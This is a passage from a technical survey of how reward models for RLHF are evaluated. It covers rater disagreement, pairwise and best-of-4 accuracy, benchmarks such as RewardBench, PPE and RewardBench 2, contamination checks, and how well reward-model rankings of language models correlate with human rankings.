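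*TripScore* (2025), which evaluates travel plans, applies a version of this correction with three possible verdicts. Its annotators agreed in pairs 71.7% of the time, which implies that each matched the hidden true label 83.9% of the time. The correction then raises an automatic evaluator's raw agreement from 60.3% to 68.9%. The paper also predicts that all three annotators should agree on 59.4% of comparisons, and they agreed on 59.0%. This match only weakly supports the assumptions. With two verdicts, the prediction would always come true, because the pairwise rate determines how often three people are unanimous. With three verdicts, the comparison tests only how often all three annotators differ.

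### When disagreement is not noise

The calculation assumes that every rater is equally reliable on every pair and that errors are independent. The same agreement rate of 73% can arise in quite different ways:

| What lies behind 73% agreement | Best accuracy with one score for everyone | Best accuracy if the model knows who is asking |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same taste, but each rater errs on 16% of pairs | 84% | 84% |
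| Raters all agree on 46% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest | 73% | 73% |
| 84% of raters always want one kind of answer and 16% always want the other | 84% | 100% |

The coin-tossing case shows that 84% is an upper bound. Let $q_i$ be the share of raters on the majority's side of pair $i$, and let $d_i = 2q_i - 1$. The agreement rate is then $(1 + \text{mean of } d_i^2)/2$, and the ceiling is $(1 + \text{mean of } d_i)/2$. Since $d_i$ lies between 0 and 1, its mean is at least the mean of $d_i^2$ and at most the square root of the mean of $d_i^2$. The ceiling against single labels is therefore between 73% and 84%.

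With two groups, the formula gives the right number for the wrong reason, because neither group has made a mistake. A model that perfectly predicts the majority's preference never satisfies the minority, and collecting more labels only makes it more certain what the majority prefers. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and as signal when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites evidence that majority voting can under-represent some social groups. It also cites PRISM, a study of 1,500 people from 75 countries whose preferences varied with the person and the context.

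*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some labels reflect no underlying preference, and that researchers should identify these before deciding how to combine people's views. Such labels are arbitrary choices, neither mistakes nor expressions of value. Asking the same people twice would help identify them, since someone with a settled preference should repeat the choice, while someone who chose at random often won't. Comparing agreement within and between groups would help reveal differences in values.

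A panel of raters can at least separate clear pairs from contested ones. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences between AI-generated graphic designs, has five raters per pair and recommends reporting accuracy separately by how the panel split. On average, 74.1% of a panel sided with its majority, compared with the 68.8% expected if all five raters chose at random. The random figure is well above 50% because each rater's own vote helps to form the majority. The paper treats any model accuracy above 78% on this data as suspect.

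Conflicting values also affect training. In early experiments for Skywork-Reward-V2, when Liu and colleagues mixed pairs that expressed opposite preferences, their reward models tended to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. Written descriptions of each pair helped avoid such conflicts, but the team questions whether one reward model can represent the full range of human preferences.

### A benchmark where the right answer depends on the user

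*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on what particular users want. It builds on LaMP-QA, a dataset that pairs each question with the user's earlier questions and a rubric listing the points that user wants the answer to cover. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, one per user, on arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that follows the rubric (chosen) and one that deliberately avoids it (rejected).

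Five annotators then divided the material among themselves and rated the answers from 1 to 5. On the user's rubric, chosen answers averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across the three subjects, and rejected answers averaged 1.44 to 1.49. The rejected answers also scored 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness, so Ma and colleagues' statement that the two kinds of answer are otherwise of similarly high quality is only roughly true.

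By default, the reward models see the question and the answers but nothing about the user:

| Judge | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 1B | 62.1% | 70.8% | 67.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3B | 60.9% | 70.4% | 69.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 66.6% | 67.0% | 71.9% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Gemini-3-Flash, given the user's profile and rubric | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |

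Gemini-3-Flash was the best of the models tested without the rubric, but it had written all the answers, which may have helped it. Larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

Judges that know nothing about the user score above 50% because many personal wishes are also common ones. One rubric, for example, includes advice on communicating with a supervisor, which most people with that problem would want. Style may contribute a little too. A simple classifier given only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" scored 61% to 65% after training on the benchmark's own pairs. But when Ma and colleagues had another model paraphrase every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most about 2 points, so the reward models probably weren't relying on wording alone.

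Adding the user's earlier questions to the reward model's input lowered its accuracy. When a second model first turned those questions into a predicted rubric, results recovered and were often better than the original. This pattern makes sense because ordinary reward models have never trained on such histories and have to work out what an old question implies about a new one.

The near-perfect scores with the rubric show that the labels follow from the rubrics. They don't show that the users would have made the same choices, because no user ever compared the two answers. The benchmark also never presents the same pair to two people who want opposite things, which would be the most direct test of personal preference. A low score therefore shows that a reward model misses unstated wishes, and says less about how it handles real conflicts between people. (Ma and colleagues also report correlations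 with the quality of trained models, which belong with the later discussion of whether benchmark scores predict that quality.)

### Does closer agreement mean a better reward model?

Reward models are usually compared on the strength of an argument like this:

1. A reward model's job is to predict which answers people want.
2. Raters' choices show which answers people want.
3. The pairs in the test resemble the answers that the model will later score.
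4. So a reward model that agrees more often with raters is better.

A reward model that learns from many people's choices can average out their individual mistakes. Bai and colleagues tested theirs on comparisons that researchers had written to capture helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It scored 86%, while another team had reported an average of 75% for people. Later sections discuss whether test pairs resemble the answers that a policy produces in training.

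Raters can want a correct answer and still choose a wrong one. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred answers with broken links. Labels also depend on the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person could correctly label the same pair differently at each stage. People's liking for longer answers can also lead them to choose a worse one.

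Suppose that in 80% of pairs of answers, raters pick the correct answer 84% of the time. In the other 20%, the wrong answer is confident and well written, and only 30% of raters pick the correct one. A reward model that always scores the correct answer higher matches $0.8 \times 84\% + 0.2 \times 30\%$, or 73%, of the labels. A model that always scores the more popular answer higher matches 81%, even though it is wrong on a fifth of the pairs. Using the majority vote of a very large panel as the label would widen the gap, with the first model matching 80% of the labels and the second 100%.

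One remedy is to test against each standard separately. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built one test from 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes and another from questions with checkable answers. In pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer, ArmoRM and the 8B version of Skywork-Reward scored the correct one higher only 61% of the time on average, and the best reward model did so 69% of the time. Frick and colleagues assume that experts would always prefer the correct answer. This is reasonable for most of these questions but not all, since a model can guess the right option and support it with nonsense. They removed questions that models almost always got wrong, partly to avoid such lucky guesses. Generative reward models have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues point out that a model with only two answers to choose from can reach the right verdict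 through an unreliable critique.

Defenders of human preference can reply that there is no other standard for matters of taste. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA give the example of an engaging story, whose creativity, pace and plot nobody can verify. If most readers prefer one story to another, nothing can prove them wrong, and a reward model that disagrees has failed to predict their taste.

This reply seems right, but it doesn't apply to factual mistakes, and low agreement is not a reliable sign that a question is a matter of taste. Agreement in HREF was lowest on open questions, which include factual ones such as whether tomatoes contain MSG. Even on numerical reasoning, where there is usually a right answer, one rater in four disagreed with the others. And when a question is purely a matter of taste, the majority has no special authority over a reader who likes something else, so researchers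 still have to decide whose preferences the reward model should predict.

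## Benchmarks that measure pairwise accuracy

A reward model benchmark consists of prompts, answers and labels marking which answer should rank higher. Its builders must choose one of the standards described in the previous section to set those labels, such as a single person's vote or a verified solution, and their choice greatly affects the scores. ArmoRM, for example, ranks 90% of pairs correctly on one popular benchmark and 61% on another.

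### Pairwise and best-of-4 accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer higher:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[r(x_i, y_{c,i}) > r(x_i, y_{r,i})\big]$$

Each pair counts as 1 if the reward model scores the preferred response above the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. Random scores give 50% accuracy on average. Only the sign of the margin between the two scores matters, so a margin of 0.01 in the right direction counts as much as a margin of 5.

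In the best-of-4 variant, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model gets credit only if the right answer scores above all three. Random scores give 25%. This is a stricter test of the same ability. Suppose a reward model has a pairwise accuracy of $a$. In Bradley–Terry terms, the right answer then has $a/(1-a)$ times the strength of each wrong one, and its share of the combined strength of all four is

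$$\frac{a}{a + 3(1-a)} = \frac{a}{3-2a}$$

Under the formula, a pairwise accuracy of 80% corresponds to a best-of-4 accuracy of 57%, 90% to 75%, and 95% to 86%. The formula treats all prompts as equally hard, so it may overstate the drop. A reward model that is always right on 80% of prompts and guesses on the rest also has a pairwise accuracy of 90%, but it scores 85% on best-of-4. Changing the format alone can therefore lower a score of 90% by roughly 5 to 15 points.

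### What each benchmark tests

Six benchmarks appear in most comparisons of open reward models. One of them, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts with different standards. Liu and colleagues, Frick and colleagues and Malik and colleagues describe them as follows:

| Benchmark | Prompts | What decides the right answer | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (2024) | 2,985 pairs from 23 existing sources | How the pair was constructed, with a manual check | Pairwise |
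| RM-Bench (2024) | Same pool as RewardBench | A small error placed in one answer | Pairwise, three levels of difficulty |
| RMB (2024) | User conversations, 49 types of task | GPT-4's ratings, with a human check | Pairwise and best-of-n |
| PPE human preference (2024) | 16,038 Chatbot Arena battles | The visitor's vote | Pairwise |
| PPE correctness (2024) | 2,555 questions from five existing tests | Answer keys and programs | Pairwise and best-of-n |
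| JudgeBench (2024) | Hard questions from existing tests | Known correct answers | Pairwise |
| RewardBench 2 (2025) | 1,865, about 70% of them unpublished user prompts | Depends on the domain | Best-of-4, with a special score for ties |

RewardBench was the first of these benchmarks and became the standard. It has four categories: chat, chat-hard, safety and reasoning. Some of its pairs match correct code with a buggy version, and others match a refusal with an answer to a dangerous request. The final score is the average of the four categories, which can hide a low score in one of them. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArmoRM scored 96.9% on chat, 97.3% on reasoning and 90.5% on safety, but only 76.8% on chat-hard.

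RM-Bench makes the two answers nearly identical in content, sometimes with a single changed word that introduces an error. Its builders also vary the style, and at the hardest level the wrong answer has the more attractive one.

RMB covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 rates each answer against principles written for that prompt, and people then check the results. JudgeBench began as a test for language models that act as judges, and covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

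Frick and colleagues built the human-preference half of PPE from 50,000 Chatbot Arena battles between 20 strong models, balanced so that each model appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful content, then drew the final sample from the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people, and 55% of the prompts are in English. Ties don't count towards accuracy.

The correctness half takes its questions from tests of general knowledge, mathematics, graduate-level science, writing short programs and following precise instructions. One of four language models writes 32 answers to each question, and the original test's method marks each answer right or wrong. Each question then yields five pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. Since both answers in a pair come from the same language model, a reward model can't succeed merely by recognising which language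 model is stronger.

RewardBench 2 uses a different procedure for each of its six domains. The last two columns give the scores of the 2024 Skywork-Reward model and its 2025 successor, both based on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Domain | Prompts | Source of the wrong answers | Check | Skywork 2024 | Skywork-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Natural errors, and errors made on request | Two language models must agree | 69.9 | 84.6 |
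| Precise instructions | 160 | Natural | A program tests the constraint | 42.5 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | Natural | Majority vote, then manual check | 62.8 | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | Natural, and made on request | Rubrics, GPT-4o and manual check | 93.3 | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt | Manual check of the method only | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | Made on request | Manual check | 74.1 | 81.2 |

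A typical "focus" prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three wrong answers instead discuss its effects on post-war diplomacy, the environment and American public opinion. A typical "precise instructions" prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence, and the wrong answers are good except that some sentences lack the emoji.

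All six domains count equally towards the final score, whatever their size, so one prompt in the ties domain affects the score about five times as much as one prompt in the focus domain.

### The "Ties" score

Many questions have several equally good answers. Malik and colleagues use the request "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without scoring any right answer much higher than the other right ones.

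The Ties score is a weighted combination of two checks. One asks whether all right answers score above all wrong answers. The other asks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. Take three imaginary reward models, with brown as the wrong answer, and measure the gap from the lowest right answer to brown:

| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown | Spread among right answers | Gap to brown |
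|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| B | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| C | 2.3 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.1 |

Model A passes both checks. Model B scores every right answer above brown, but the gap between its scores for red and violet is far larger than the gap between violet and brown. Model C fails both checks because brown outscores violet.

Models A and B would score the same on ordinary accuracy but train very different policies. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, training with model B would multiply the odds of red against violet by $e^{2.8}$, or about 16, and the odds of violet against brown by only 1.35. It would mostly teach the policy to answer "red". Small reward models do especially badly on the ties domain. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 79.4 on focus but 34.0 on ties.

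### Scores of the four families

Liu and colleagues ran all four families on all of these benchmarks. The table shows their results, except that the PPE preference score for Eurus-RM-7B comes from Frick and colleagues:

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench | PPE preference | PPE correctness | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.3 | 69.0 | 65.5 | 58.4 | 62.0 | 60.5 | 58.1 |
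| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 90.4 | 69.2 | 64.6 | 59.7 | 60.6 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 92.9 | 72.0 | 65.7 | 64.1 | 60.2 | 60.4 | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 64.7 | 66.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 71.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 82.6 | 81.2 | 73.4 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 78.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.4 | 92.8 | 86.4 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 83.4 | 84.1 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 86.7 | 73.1 | 73.8 | 59.8 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 64.9 |

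The 2024 models look strong on RewardBench but weak on almost every other benchmark. On PPE preference, their scores fall within two points of each other, and a program that always picks the longer answer scores 59.8%, within a point of ArmoRM and URM. Higher scores were possible, since GPT-4o reached 67.7%, though single votes are too noisy to expect a score near 100%.

Small differences in this table deserve little trust. Liu and colleagues measured 59.6% for Eurus-RM-7B on PPE preference, against Frick and colleagues' 62.0%, so whether Eurus beats ArmoRM depends on who ran the test. For ArmoRM on JudgeBench, Liu and colleagues report 59.7%, while Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, report 53.2%. Differences in how evaluators format the conversation could produce such gaps. (Sampling error adds to them, as the section on testing differences explains.)

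Skywork-Reward-V2 scores well above the earlier open models. The experimental 8B version, which was also trained on the swapped pairs, scores even higher, at 97.8% on RewardBench and 86.5% on RewardBench 2.

Two papers from autumn 2026 propose new designs, but neither outperforms Skywork-Reward-V2. Wang and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution. Their diffusion model draws 32 samples from it and takes the mean. The model averages 66.2% over six tests, against 76.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. Its largest gain over ArmoRM is on RMB, but this probably reflects a mismatch in the comparison. The model's 78.0% on RMB covers only the pairwise format, whereas the baselines' scores, taken from Liu and colleagues, appear to include the harder best-of-n format too. Averaging the model's reported results for the two formats gives about 70%, the same as for FsfairX, the reward model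 whose network it uses.

Chen and colleagues train a generative reward model that writes its own criteria, judges two answers on each, and then picks one. During training, a separate model that is given only one criterion at a time checks those intermediate judgements. The 8B version reaches 87.2% on RewardBench and 75.7% on RM-Bench. Its average is the highest in their comparison, but they leave out Skywork-Reward-V2, which scores higher on both benchmarks.

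Large general-purpose language models do better than reward models where an answer takes work to check. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2% at its highest effort setting, compared with 80.0% for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. On the mathematics domain of RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 89.8 and the Skywork model 77.6, although the Skywork model had the higher overall score on that benchmark.

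Newer language models outperform scalar reward models by a wider margin on a recent legal benchmark. *LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 preference pairs on Chinese legal tasks, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Legal annotators wrote criteria for each question. Rules or a language model scored the answers against these criteria, and the team kept only pairs on which a human checker agreed with the automatic judgment. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 86.9%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 85.0% and GPT-5.5 with 83.7%. The best scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reached 78.1%.

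### Why scores fall on newer benchmarks

By the end of 2024, RewardBench had become saturated, meaning it no longer separated good reward models from better ones. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open models and found that as RewardBench scores increased from about 80% to over 90%, scores on other benchmarks rose, fell or stayed the same.

The layers that ArmoRM adds to FsfairX raised the RewardBench score from 84.7% to 90.4%, but the average over the other six columns of the table above fell from 64.6% to 63.5%. The 1.7B model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scores 90.3% on RewardBench, almost the same as ArmoRM, but averages 72.7% on the other six.

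Malik and colleagues report that leading models score 20 points or more lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, because RewardBench 2 requires models to pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. By the formula above, this change alone should lower ArmoRM's score from 90.4% to about 76% and Skywork v0.2's from 93.1% to about 82%. Their actual scores are 66.5% and 71.8%, so the format leaves roughly 10 points of each model's drop unexplained.

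How the wrong answers were made probably explains much of the difference in scores between benchmarks. When a benchmark's builders create wrong answers by altering right ones or changing the prompt, all the wrong answers may share some recognisable feature. Frick and colleagues object to this practice because it biases "how errors look and occur", whereas a policy in training makes its own errors. ArmoRM's results on code are consistent with their objection. It scored 97.3% on RewardBench's reasoning category, which includes pairs of correct and buggy programs. On PPE's programming questions, where a language model made the mistakes without being told to, it scored 54%, barely above chance, and the 2024 Skywork model scored 52%.

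The domains of RewardBench 2 show a similar pattern. The 2024 Skywork model scored 96.2 on focus, where the wrong answers came from altered prompts. It scored far lower on mathematics and precise instructions, where the wrong answers contain errors that models made without altered prompts. This is weaker evidence, because spotting an off-topic answer may be easier than checking a calculation.

ArmoRM's results don't support another plausible explanation, that reward models trained on GPT-4's ratings may score well on benchmarks labeled by GPT-4 because they have learned to reproduce the same judgments. GPT-4 supplied most of ArmoRM's training ratings as well as the ratings behind RMB, yet ArmoRM scores 64.6% on RMB, below FsfairX's 70.2%.

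There is better evidence that developers had tuned their models to RewardBench, deliberately or not. Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models without aiming at either version of the benchmark. For 17 of these models, scores on the two versions correlated at 0.97. The correlation was weaker for other developers' models, which they read as a sign that those developers had optimised for version 1. However, they had deliberately included models of widely varying quality among the 17, which raises the correlation, so the contrast is only suggestive.

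Developers can tune a reward model to a benchmark without using the test questions, by picking training data that suits the test. Malik and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on the 2024 Skywork pairs and on the Tulu 3 mixture of 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had labelled.

| Training data | Focus | Safety | Factuality | Average of all six domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 92.3 | 92.0 | 62.5 | 70.5 |
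| Tulu 3 | 76.2 | 86.7 | 75.4 | 69.4 |
| Both | 90.7 | 89.6 | 74.3 | 72.8 |

With the Skywork data, scores rose 16 points on focus, the domain closest to RewardBench's chat-hard category, but fell 13 points on factuality, which RewardBench does not test separately. A developer who relied only on RewardBench would have seen an improvement without knowing that factuality had declined.

### Training data that overlaps with the test

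Contamination, the presence of test material in the training data, is a more direct problem. Version 0.2 of the first Skywork preference dataset left out about 5,000 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench, and its developers then retrained both models on the smaller set.

After the clean-up, the 8B model's RewardBench score rose from 92.5% to 93.1%, and the 27B model's from 93.8% to 94.3%. Scores changed more on tests unrelated to the overlap. For example, the 8B model fell from 71.8% to 64.7% on RM-Bench, while the 27B model gained three points on PPE preference. Overlapping prompts therefore seem to have contributed little to the high RewardBench scores, which should have dropped if the overlap had inflated them. However, with only one training run per version, noise could easily hide a small effect. The clean-up also removed only the overlap, so the dataset may still have suited the benchmark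 in other ways.

Skywork-Reward-V2 reports much higher PPE scores than earlier open models. Its Llama-3.1-8B model scored 77.3% on PPE preference and 83.4% on PPE correctness, while the best earlier open model scored 64.2% and 64.4%. The strongest judge that Frick and colleagues tried on the preference half, an ensemble of language models, scored 68.6%.

Liu and colleagues checked in two rounds whether their training data overlapped with their evaluation benchmarks, which include PPE. They first removed any training pair that shared a 13-word sequence with the opening prompt of any benchmark item. This filter would miss prompts with fewer than 13 words. They then searched the prompts and both answers for shared sequences of 5 to 13 words, and used a language model to separate coincidental phrases from real overlap. The second round found no further contamination. They give no separate count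 for PPE.

These checks are fairly strict, so copied test items probably don't explain the scores. They can't rule out paraphrased prompts or training data chosen because it raised benchmark scores. The paper evaluates each step in its pipeline by the average score on these same benchmarks, so the pipeline may be tuned to them.

The V2 models share the same 26 million training pairs, yet their scores differ and their ranking changes between benchmarks, which remains puzzling. The Llama-3.1-8B version averages 85.8% over the seven benchmark scores, ahead of the Qwen3-8B version at 79.3% and the Llama-3.2-3B version at 77.1%. On LegalRewardBench, which appeared more than a year later, Qwen3-8B leads with 78.1%, followed by Llama-3.2-3B at 71.4% and Llama-3.1-8B at 70.9%.

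Language explains some of this, since over 95% of the V2 training pairs are in English and the legal tasks are in Chinese. When Huang and colleagues used the underlying chat models directly as judges, Qwen3-8B beat Llama-3.1-8B by 8 points, about the same as the gap between the two reward models. But language doesn't obviously explain why the 8B Llama version lost its entire lead over the 3B version. That loss is what one would expect if the larger model had adapted to the older benchmarks, but one specialised test isn't enough to establish that it had.

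Frick and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is a real possibility for any public benchmark, and point out that anyone with access to Chatbot Arena's records can repeat their procedure on new votes. If the V2 models scored much lower on votes cast after their release, that would suggest that their PPE scores reflect adaptation to the old set, although people's tastes and the competing models would also have changed.

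### Testing on the pairs where reward models disagree

A fixed benchmark spends most of its items on pairs that all good reward models rank correctly. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, instead pick the test items on which two reward models differ most. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Take 1,000 prompts from six language model benchmarks and have a language model rewrite them into more complex variants, so that reward models are less likely to have seen them.
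2. Collect five answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models.
3. Score every answer with ten reward models, and rescale each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
4. For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, select the ten answer pairs with the greatest discrepancy between their margins.
5. Ask a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which answer is better in each of the resulting 450 cases, and turn the wins and losses into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula.

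If $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the rescaled scores of reward models A and B, the discrepancy on answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ is

$$D = \Big| \big[s_A(y_1) - s_A(y_2)\big] - \big[s_B(y_1) - s_B(y_2)\big] \Big|$$

Suppose reward model A scores two answers at 0.9 and 0.2, while reward model B scores them at 0.3 and 0.6. A's margin is 0.7 and B's is −0.3, so the margins differ by 1.0. If the judge prefers the first answer, the case counts as a win for A, which scored that answer higher than the second.

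The resulting ranking looks very different from that of RewardBench 2. For the eight reward models that Liu and colleagues also tested:

| Reward model | Rank among ten | Agreement with the judge | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 91.6% | 75.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 2 | 74.8% | 76.7 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 4 | 49.9% | 73.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 5 | 48.3% | 66.5 |
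| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 44.1% | 73.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 7 | 37.6% | 78.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 26.0% | 74.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | 24.9% | 84.1 |

The model with the highest RewardBench 2 score came last, below a small reward model from 2023. Luo and colleagues conclude that static benchmarks may overestimate the top-scoring model's robustness.

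The ranking changed little over five runs with different prompts and language models, whereas rankings from randomly chosen pairs varied much more. It also depends little on the choice of judge. On a sample of 200 pairs, Claude agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro on 95% and with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5%.

An agreement rate of 24.9% covers only the selected pairs on which two reward models disagree, so it does not mean that the model is wrong three times out of four in general. On each of these pairs, exactly one of the two models can match the judge. The average agreement over all ten models is 49.9%, so if some models score above 50%, others must score below it, however good all ten are.

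Some of those disputes are also about taste. In one published example, the question is what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff, and both answers correctly explain that mass suicide among lemmings is a myth. The judge chose the more comprehensive answer and a Skywork model scored the shorter one higher, which is a minor failure at most.

The rescaling may also introduce a bias. If a reward model gives a few answers extreme scores, rescaling pushes its other scores closer together and shrinks its usual margins. Suppose B's margins mostly lie between −0.1 and 0.1, while A's go up to 0.8. The largest discrepancies will then occur where A's margin is large, almost regardless of B's scores. On those pairs, B's choices may be close to chance, so A would tend to be right more often even if the two models were equally accurate overall. Selecting pairs by how each model's margins rank, instead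 of by rescaled scores, would test whether this bias contributed to the V2 models' poor results.

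## Agreement on single answers and correlation across systems

Pairwise accuracy measures how well a reward model judges single pairs of answers, but developers also use reward models to decide which of two language models is better overall. A reward model can do this well without high pairwise accuracy, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee that it will. In one test, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked 20 language models much as people did, even though it agreed with only 56.6% of human votes on pairs of answers, a lower rate than that of a program that always picks the longer answer.

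### Four measures

Researchers call each language model in such a ranking a system. They collect a reward model's scores for many answers from each system, turn them into wins and losses, and compare the resulting order with the order from human votes. Common measures are:

- Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks: $\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$, where $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s two ranks and $n$ is the number of systems.
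- Kendall's correlation, which counts pairs of systems: $\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$, where $C$ pairs have the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs have opposite orders.
- Row-wise Pearson correlation, which compares win rates: $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathrm{corr}(\hat{w}_i, w_i)$, where $\hat{w}_i$ and $w_i$ list system $i$'s win rates against the other systems according to the reward model and to people.
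- The Brier score, the mean squared error of a set of forecasts: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_k (p_k - o_k)^2$, where $p_k$ is the forecast probability and $o_k$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose people rank five systems A, B, C, D, E and a reward model ranks them B, A, C, E, D. Four systems are off by one place, so Spearman's correlation is 0.8. Two of the ten pairs are in the wrong order, so Kendall's $\tau$ is 0.6. Kendall's $\tau$ is easier to interpret, because $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of pairs in the right order, here 80%.

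### Results for 20 systems

Frick and colleagues computed all four measures on the Chatbot Arena votes in PPE. Their Brier score concerns forecasts of which system ranks higher, not of who wins a single battle. In the table, the correlations are percentages, and the last column follows from Kendall's correlation:

| Judge | Agreement with votes | Spearman | Kendall | Row-wise Pearson | Brier score | Pairs in wrong order (of 190) |
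|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 67.7 | 96.2 | 86.3 | 81.1 | 0.06 | 13 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 93.2 | 82.1 | 80.7 | 0.07 | 17 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9 | 81.2 | 67.4 | 70.5 | 0.15 | 31 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 88.1 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 0.11 | 27 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 0.22 | 46 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6 | 89.2 | 76.8 | 71.9 | 0.10 | 22 |
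| Always picks the longer answer | 59.8 | 33.5 | 29.5 | 32.0 | 0.33 | 67 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 95.5 | 84.2 | 70.0 | 0.07 | 15 |

Eurus agrees with slightly more votes than ArmoRM but puts twice as many pairs of systems in the wrong order. The 27B Skywork model has the lowest accuracy of any reward model in the test but the highest Spearman correlation.

A Spearman correlation above 90% is less impressive than it sounds because the 20 systems range from Llama-3-8B to GPT-4o, so many of the pairs are easy to order. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports correlations of around 95% between Chatbot Arena and automatic rankings that use language models as judges.

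### Why weak agreement can still give a good ranking

Suppose people prefer system A to system B in 60% of battles, and a reward model matches each vote with a probability of 65%, whichever system won. The reward model picks A when it matches a vote for A or misses a vote for B:

$$0.60 \times 0.65 + 0.40 \times 0.35 = 0.53$$

More generally, if A's win rate is $w$ among people and $\hat{w}$ according to a reward model with accuracy $a$, then

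$$\hat{w} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2a - 1)\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

If human judges prefer system A's answers in 60% of battles, a reward model that matches their choices 65% of the time will prefer A's answers in about 53%. A's lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 3, but A still comes first. If accuracy is the same for every pair of systems, all leads shrink by the same factor, so any accuracy above 50% reproduces the human ranking after enough battles.

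The number of battles needed grows by a factor of roughly $1/(2a-1)^2$, which is 11 at 65% accuracy. With 100 votes, people would put A ahead about 98% of the time. The reward model would do so about 73% of the time with 100 battles and 97% with 1,000. Each system in PPE appears in about 1,600 battles. At the 77.3% accuracy that Liu and colleagues report for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the factor falls to 3.4.

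The 27B Skywork model seems to be weak but fairly unbiased. It needs a lot of data to tell systems apart, but it ranks them mostly in the right order. On the hard prompts, about a third of the data, its scores gave non-overlapping confidence intervals for only 38% of system pairs, compared with 77% for Athene-RM-70B.

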